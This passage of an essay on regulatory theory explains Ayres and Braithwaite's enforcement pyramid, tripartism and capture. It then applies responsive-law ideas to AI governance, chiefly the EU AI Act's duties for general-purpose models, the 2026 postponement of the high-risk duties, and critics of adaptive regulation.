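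Finally, the public must be able to bear the harm done while the regulator escalates. Scholz counted it as a merit of tit-for-tat that the regulator "gets stuck with the sucker payoff only once" against a persistent evader. But if the violation is a disconnected gas alarm, even one may lead to an explosion. Where a first violation can kill people, the regulator has to start at a higher level of enforcement or demand proof of safety before operations begin.

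### Rules that firms write for themselves

Alongside the ladder of sanctions for a single firm, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a ladder of strategies for a whole industry. It starts with self-regulation, moves through intermediate steps such as enforced self-regulation, and ends with government commands that carry automatic penalties.

Each firm writes rules for its own circumstances, and the agency approves them or sends them back as too weak. Outside groups can comment on the rules. The firm then sets up an internal inspection team, and government inspectors check that the team is independent and tough. If managers overrule the team, its director must tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. The state can punish violations of the firm's rules as it would violations of public ones.

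The argument for this scheme is that insiders can see more than government inspectors. At one Australian drug plant that Braithwaite studied, three inspectors from the American parent company arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. A company's quality manager could also slip under-strength samples into the laboratory's work to see whether staff reported them, which a government inspector had no legal power to do. Insiders who are able to catch violations may not be willing to do so, which is why the scheme includes a duty to report. The scheme needs a firm large enough to have an inspection team, so a bakery with four staff would still need the city's inspector.

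### Capture and the third player

Cooperation and corruption both depend on long relationships. Ayres and Braithwaite saw that an inspector who visits the same firms for years learns to work with them and also learns who might pay a bribe. Rotating inspectors, the usual remedy for corruption, also destroys the cooperation.

They modelled regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to favour the interests of those it regulates, by having the agency value the firm's payoff, with weight a, as well as its own. With the numbers from the table, the agency gets 5a if it lets a firm cheat and 1 if it punishes the firm, so it prefers to let the firm cheat when a is greater than 1/5.

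A little sympathy can also do good, because it stops an agency from punishing firms that cooperate. Punishing a cooperative firm gives the agency 5(1 − a), against 3 for leaving it alone, so the temptation disappears only when a passes 2/5. With these payoffs, an agency sympathetic enough to spare honest firms has already stopped punishing dishonest ones. With other payoffs, it can start sparing honest firms before it stops punishing dishonest ones. Ayres and Braithwaite hoped that professional culture would separate the two effects by leading colleagues to disapprove of both harshness towards honest firms and leniency towards dishonest ones.

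Their main safeguard was tripartism, which gives public interest groups a formal role. A group gets the information the regulator has, a seat at the negotiations, and the same right to sue or prosecute. In a bakery, an elected union representative would walk round with the inspector, attend the closing meeting, and be able to bring a case if the inspector wouldn't. The firm would have to win over the agency and every such group to cheat safely. If the agency and three groups each cost the same to capture, capturing them all costs four times as much as capturing the agency alone. Groups can be captured too, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups ready to replace them.

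Some groups may prefer conflict to a settlement. *Responsive Regulation* argues that exclusion encourages this, because a group that rarely gets a say has good reason to take as much as it can when it does. This is plausible for a trade union with members to satisfy. It is less convincing for a group that raises money through public confrontation, although the book's answer in that case is to show members what cooperation has won them.

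### The evidence

Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had studied 96 Australian regulatory agencies and sorted them statistically by how they enforced the law. One cluster, the "benign big guns", had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over banks but relied on quiet pressure. This fits the pyramid, but as Ayres and Braithwaite admit, the data couldn't show whether these agencies achieved their goals. The study also found that agencies prosecuted less when they regulated few firms in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back and hired from that industry, which are conditions for both cooperation and capture.

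Scholz came closer to testing results. He compared how well enforcement by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration prevented injuries to workers across 34 states. Enforcement was more effective where officials cooperated with most firms and concentrated their force on the "bad apples". It was less effective where labour was more involved, but this is weak evidence against tripartism. Scholz measured involvement by complaints per worker, and workers may complain more because enforcement is already failing. Filing a complaint is also very different from taking part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm.

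For more recent support, John Braithwaite points to a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, and to a study by Ka Wai Choi and colleagues of responsive enforcement and company disclosure. The review covers deterrence in general, and evidence that enforcement reduces corporate crime would not by itself show that persuading first works better than fining first. Regulatory Frontlines concluded in 2020 that the overall success of responsive regulation remained unclear. Rorie's 2015 literature review, *Responsive Regulation*, reported that American agencies had not formally adopted the approach and that researchers had neglected parts of the original theory. The pyramid is therefore better supported as a description of how many regulators behave than as a way to get better results.

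### Objections and replies

Lawyers object that the pyramid treats like cases differently. If two bakeries commit the same breach, one may get advice and the other a fine. Scott replies that agencies should publish their enforcement policies and practices, as the British government encouraged in its 1998 Enforcement Concordat. Publication works well against secrecy, but it reduces unequal treatment only if the policy ties each response to conduct that an outsider can check, such as a missed repair date, rather than to an inspector's sense of the owner's attitude.

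Silbey criticised agencies that respond to whoever comes to them. The Massachusetts consumer protection office she studied mediated individual complaints, so a dishonest firm could pay off the few customers who persisted and keep what it had taken from the rest. Ayres and Braithwaite accept this but answer that organised groups would push an agency to look for the pattern behind the complaints. Their answer depends on tripartism, so it does not help an agency that adopts only the enforcement pyramid.

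Scott reports that other critics see the British reforms as a neoliberal programme that gives priority to soft measures even where a firm deserves hard ones. The theory requires escalation, but a government that cuts the inspectorate can keep the soft measures at the base of the pyramid and let the harder ones weaken. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, wanted regulators to respond to more than the firm's cooperation. In Scott's summary, regulators should also consider how firms understand enforcement, what pressures other institutions put on firms, and the limits of the regulator's own tools. John Braithwaite has since widened the theory himself, adding a second pyramid of supports for firms that do well and a "networked" version for poor countries, where the state struggles to escalate against powerful corporations.

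### Responsive and reflexive approaches compared

In *The Pluralization of Regulation*, Parker (2008) calls the pyramid probably the most famous example of the responsive ideal in business regulation. In her account, politics sets broad public values, and law brings them into firms while leaving as much of the detail as possible to the people affected. Under Teubner's reflexive law, lawmakers can require a company to disclose, audit, consult and justify its decisions, but only the company can weigh the interests involved.

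Parker thinks either approach is dangerous alone. Responsive law depends on politics to produce just goals, and in a divided society one group may impose its goals on the others. Reflexive law depends on good procedures to lead people to shared values, but a company's procedures may turn social values into market ones. Parker also notices that Teubner's own contract example contains substantive aims, since a law that seeks to "equalize bargaining power" presupposes that equality matters. Her combined version uses principles of both substance and procedure to criticise what firms and groups do, and revises those principles in the light of experience.

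Enforced self-regulation already comes close to this. The bakery chain writes its own gas rules, which is the reflexive part, and the agency rejects them if they fall below a minimum set by the legislature. Parker adds a requirement to revise the minimum too.

### From legal orders to enforcement

That requirement was central in 1978 but marginal by 1992. Nonet and Selznick's officials responded to a rule's purpose and to the people it affected, while Ayres and Braithwaite's regulator responds mainly to the firm's conduct. Purpose still matters at the base of the pyramid, where a cooperative inspector would excuse the bakery with self-closing ovens from its pointless log. But if the inspector insists on the log, each refusal moves the owner up a level, and nothing in the pyramid prompts anyone to ask whether the rule deserves enforcement. If half the city's bakeries ignore a rule, the game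 treats this only as widespread evasion. Ayres and Braithwaite say they consider tripartism as a way to implement rules "that have already been settled", though they allow that a broader version might help make them.

Responsive regulation also has a narrower theory of authority. Nonet and Selznick had tried to explain how a legal order gains legitimacy and how it slides back into repression. Ayres and Braithwaite have a republican political theory that values citizen participation, but they give the danger of regression a single paragraph, in which they call for appeals to independent courts, legal limits on sanctions and oversight by elected representatives. These are sensible protections for a bakery owner facing a vindictive inspector, but they don't explain why officials who once gave reasons stop giving them.

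The narrowing gave regulators something they could use right away and gave researchers claims definite enough to test. Readers also did some of the narrowing. Scott withdrew his earlier criticism that the book centred too much on the state, and concluded that scholars and officials had been slow to take up what it said about business and civil society. John Braithwaite now says responsive regulation is about tripartism, and considers listening more fundamental than the pyramid. An agency that adopts the pyramid's six rungs but leaves out unions and neighbours is using the part of the theory that owes least to Nonet and Selznick.

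## Responsive law in arguments about governing AI

Few writers on AI governance, if any, cite Nonet and Selznick's 1978 book. Such a citation is most likely to appear in Indonesia, where legal scholars often apply the book's three types of law, for instance to the Job Creation Law of 2020. But an Indonesian article that calls for "responsive" AI law does not necessarily use the word in Nonet and Selznick's sense. Basir, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Regulation Formulation of AI Utilization in Indonesia*, present AI regulation as a dilemma between legal certainty and utility, and use "responsive" as a general term of praise. Arvante, Sulistyawan and Riyanto (2025), in *The Role of Legal Theory in the Era of Digital Globalization*, argue that law has fallen behind deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings made with AI. They take their theory from Roscoe Pound, who saw law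 as a tool of social engineering, and Eugen Ehrlich, who looked for "living law" in a society's customs. Pound also influenced Nonet and Selznick, which may be why the arguments sound alike.

Responsive regulation and systems theory appear more clearly in arguments about governing AI. Irfan (2025), in *Regulation of Deepfakes and Public Expression*, applies "Responsive Regulation Theory" by name to Indonesian law and finds that the government relies mostly on punishment, with little collaboration or prevention. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) cites a 2013 article on uncertainty in responsive regulation. Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, uses Luhmann and some of Teubner's later work to attack a proposal that computers should settle almost any legal question instantly. He argues that law's legitimacy comes partly from "structured friction", such as the time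 a procedure takes and the reasons a judge has to give. Teubner's tradition can therefore be used to argue against continuously adjusting law as well as to support law that learns.

The main arguments for adaptive AI regulation draw on theories other than Nonet and Selznick's. The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, starts from complexity science, the study of systems whose behaviour nobody can work out from their parts. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance*, borrow a sociological model in which rules affect individual companies and evidence goes back up to lawmakers. *MARLA* (2026), a scheme for regulatory learning under the EU's AI Act, cites "democratic experimentalism", in which local bodies try different solutions and a central body compares the results. *Between Niti and Nyaya*, by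 Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), combines Charles Lindblom's account of policy as "muddling through" with ideas from Herbert Simon, Deborah Stone and Amartya Sen. Nonet and Selznick's typology can still help to test such proposals.

### The argument for rules that officials can revise

Advocates of adaptive regulation share an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. AI changes faster than legislatures can pass statutes.
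2. Detailed rules about AI therefore go out of date quickly.
3. Public purposes, such as preventing injury and unfair treatment, change more slowly.
4. Legislators should therefore put purposes and procedures into the statute and let officials revise the detailed rules.
5. Those officials must answer for what they change.

Nonet and Selznick did not address the speed of technology. The pressures they described can take decades to build up, and a responsive official's inquiry is slow too. If a company releases a new model every few months, the agency may still be holding hearings about an older one. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* describes the difficulty differently. Lawmakers who act early may discourage discovery, those who wait may let the harm happen, and they often can't tell when the right moment has come. This account suits responsive law better, because that uncertainty is a reason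 to keep inquiring however fast the technology moves.

The 1978 book gives much firmer support to the claim that detailed rules go out of date, as in the example of the bakery's hourly gas log. But Schrepel thinks Nonet and Selznick's remedy of broader standards is not enough, because no definition could have anticipated AI agents that act with some autonomy and interact with one another. Legislators sometimes choose the wrong categories, and an official who interprets each one generously still has to use them.

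Nonet and Selznick wanted legal and political argument to keep revising public purposes. In AI law, those purposes also conflict. Article 1 of the AI Act lists the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights alongside support for innovation, so an official can justify either a stricter or a looser rule by choosing which purpose to stress.

Proposals differ on who should revise the rules. Schrepel would keep liability and fundamental rights in primary law and let the European Commission adjust technical thresholds by faster procedures. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments set the priorities and make AI companies buy oversight from licensed private regulators, who would develop the methods. Nonet and Selznick's work supports separating purpose from method, but they had a public agency in mind, and a private regulator that depends on the companies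 it oversees for income will find it harder to refuse them.

The 1978 book helps most on accountability, where it warns of a slide back into repressive law. Gaikwad and colleagues add a practical test of whether a rule creates only a duty inside an agency or also a right that an affected person can invoke. They studied 49 governance documents from 19 American states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. That state's framework directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but says it creates no enforceable right. Federal policy shows why this matters when officials can revise rules easily. A 2024 memorandum required agencies to give people notice of AI use and a chance to opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements but kept the government's own inventory of its AI systems.

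### The AI Act as a test case

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. A company that screened job applicants with AI would face strict duties, while one that ran a spam filter would not. That scheme had no obvious place for a general-purpose model, which can do both. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Future of Life Institute (his employer) and others pointed out the gap in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Member states and the European Parliament then worked out separate duties for these models and agreed on them in December 2023.

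Uuk, whose institute helped to shape the provisions, treats their late insertion as evidence that European lawmaking can adapt, while Schrepel takes it as evidence that lawmakers can't predict AI. Both may be right, but the redesign happened before the Act became law, when legislators could still change anything, so it is little evidence of how well officials can revise the Act now.

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the developers who build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers have only the last two duties, unless their model carries systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Four rows of Nonet and Selznick's table (rules, discretion,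 coercion and participation) show how responsive the arrangement is.

The rules come fairly close to the responsive type. Legislators stated the duties in general terms and told the Commission's new AI Office to organize the drafting of a Code of Practice, which was published on 10 July 2025. Providers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply, and officials can update it without amending the statute. Officials can also interpret the duties in light of their purpose. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points to important limits in the duty to report incidents, and argues that regulators should interpret that duty according to the purpose of the rules on models so that serious incidents do not go unreported.

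Discretion is more mixed. Schrepel objects that only the Commission can initiate a change, and that it largely decides for itself whether new technology calls for one. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list and, contrary to what Schrepel writes, Article 7(3) also allows it to remove them if a use no longer poses a significant risk and the overall level of protection does not fall. This is a good example of responsive discretion, since the Commission has to justify the change by the law's purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that providers, too, keep significant freedom in how they interpret and carry out their obligations, which is closer to Teubner's self-regulation than to the discretion of a responsive official who must give reasons.

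For a year the Commission could not enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models, while a taskforce of companies that had signed the code began meeting under the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes or withdrawal from the market, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Although this resembles the enforcement pyramid, the Act fixed the date of the escalation in advance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, yet the Commission got the same powers over all of them on the same day. Enforcement can therefore be responsive only in how the Commission uses those powers.

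Nearly a thousand stakeholders helped to draft the code, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the Act's democratic authorisation as the strongest of any regime it compares. It still calls the Act's legitimacy "strained" and notes a heavy reliance on providers to assess their own high-risk systems. Commenting on a draft code does not entitle a civil society group to take part when a provider later explains its compliance to the AI Office. Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism would have given the group that right, along with the power to sue.

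### The postponement

The duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, have not started. Most would have applied from 2 August 2026, but an amendment of 8 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). A key reason was the late arrival of technical standards on how to meet the duties, according to the amendment's recital, which *Regulating AI Agents* cites. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues also mention an industry letter asking for a postponement.

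A responsive lawmaker could defend the delay. The duties exist to protect people such as job applicants, and a company that doesn't know what counts as adequate testing may comply only on paper. Lawmakers also changed the dates openly, by statute and with a stated reason. In the same amendment, they tightened the law elsewhere by banning AI "nudification" apps.

The amendment is arguably opportunistic because companies asked for more time and got it, while job applicants will wait another sixteen months for protection. A more responsive amendment would have kept the original date for any duty that needs no technical standard, such as telling applicants that an employer is using AI to assess them. Companies also help to write the standards, and they have less reason to hurry if legislators extend the deadline whenever the standards are late. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before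 the old deadline, so firms that had ignored that deadline lost nothing, while firms that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to.

The postponement therefore had a reason consistent with responsive law, but weak safeguards for the people it affected. If the standards arrive and the duties begin in December 2027, the reason will look genuine. A second postponement on the same ground would be hard to distinguish from giving in to industry.

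The White House accord of September 2026 is much looser, consisting of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump. Reuters (December 2026), in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. American companies will therefore hire auditors before they know the minimum standards, whereas European lawmakers suspended duties because standards were missing. The accord is adaptive, because the parties can revise it far more easily than the EU can amend a statute. But it is not responsive in Nonet and Selznick's sense, because no legislature has fixed its purpose and it creates no legal duty that an outsider could enforce.

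### The case against chasing technology

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) says lawmakers should mostly leave new technology alone. He finds the same cycle of wonder, fear and legislation in the history of the printing press, film, comic books and video games. General law already covers most of the harm, he argues, because "fraud is still fraud" when someone commits it with AI. Tort, contract and criminal law apply to everyone, and judges extend them case by case without having to forecast anything. On this view, the common law is already adaptive, and special statutes make law brittle.

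This is a serious rival to responsive law, since it also applies general principles to new facts and requires much less of officials. But a judge can't act without a plaintiff. An applicant who never learns that AI rejected her won't sue, and a judge who hears one dispute about one product doesn't find out how the same model behaves in thousands of others. Dickinson also argues, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that legislators can't gather the local and changing knowledge they would need to regulate well. That is a strong objection to a statute that prescribes how to build a model, but a weaker one to a duty to test the model and report the results, because testing and reporting are a way to gather that knowledge.

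Dickinson is more convincing about the agencies that would do the revising. Formal rulemaking in the United States involves so many procedures that agencies often avoid it and rely on guidance and informal enforcement, which are less transparent and harder for the public to challenge. Europe's Code of Practice somewhat resembles these informal methods, and Uuk accepts that critics can reasonably ask whether so much can depend on a voluntary document. Its open drafting is a partial answer, but only if officials revise it just as openly.

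Companies also need to know what the law requires. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite studies and surveys finding that ambiguity about the AI Act makes firms hesitate to invest. Some firms also fear that joining a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of a new product, won't shield them from penalties under other laws, such as those on medical devices. Schrepel would set thresholds in advance that trigger a review, which would help companies see when a rule might change, but not what the new rule will require. A more direct protection, which responsive law would need to keep from autonomous law, is to apply a revised rule only to later conduct, so that nobody faces a penalty for having followed the old one.

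Revisable rules also give well-informed companies more chances to press for weak ones. Dickinson expects them to succeed, because each large company gains a great deal from a favourable rule while each voter loses very little. Strict rules can also help large companies. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state. The EU's main defence against capture is independent expertise. The AI Office has more than 125 staff, and a panel of 60 outside experts, who are not allowed to have ties to AI providers, can alert it to systemic risks. This is probably not enough to match the companies' knowledge of their own models. But doing nothing does not prevent capture either. Skladany warns that lawmakers who wait too long may face a new group of billionaires ready to capture whatever regulation comes later.

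Finally, a regulator that learns from experience may learn too late. Uuk's examples of systemic risk include large-scale cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats. Against these, tit-for-tat fails for the same reason as with the bakery's disconnected gas alarm. The Act partly meets this objection by requiring providers of the riskiest models to evaluate them and by allowing the Commission to order a model off the market. Withdrawal works for a model that runs on its provider's own computers, but does little once the provider has published the model's weights, the numbers people need to run it, because nobody can recall the copies. For such models, regulators have to make their strictest demands before release and learn what they can from tests and near misses, so the limits on incident reporting are a serious weakness.
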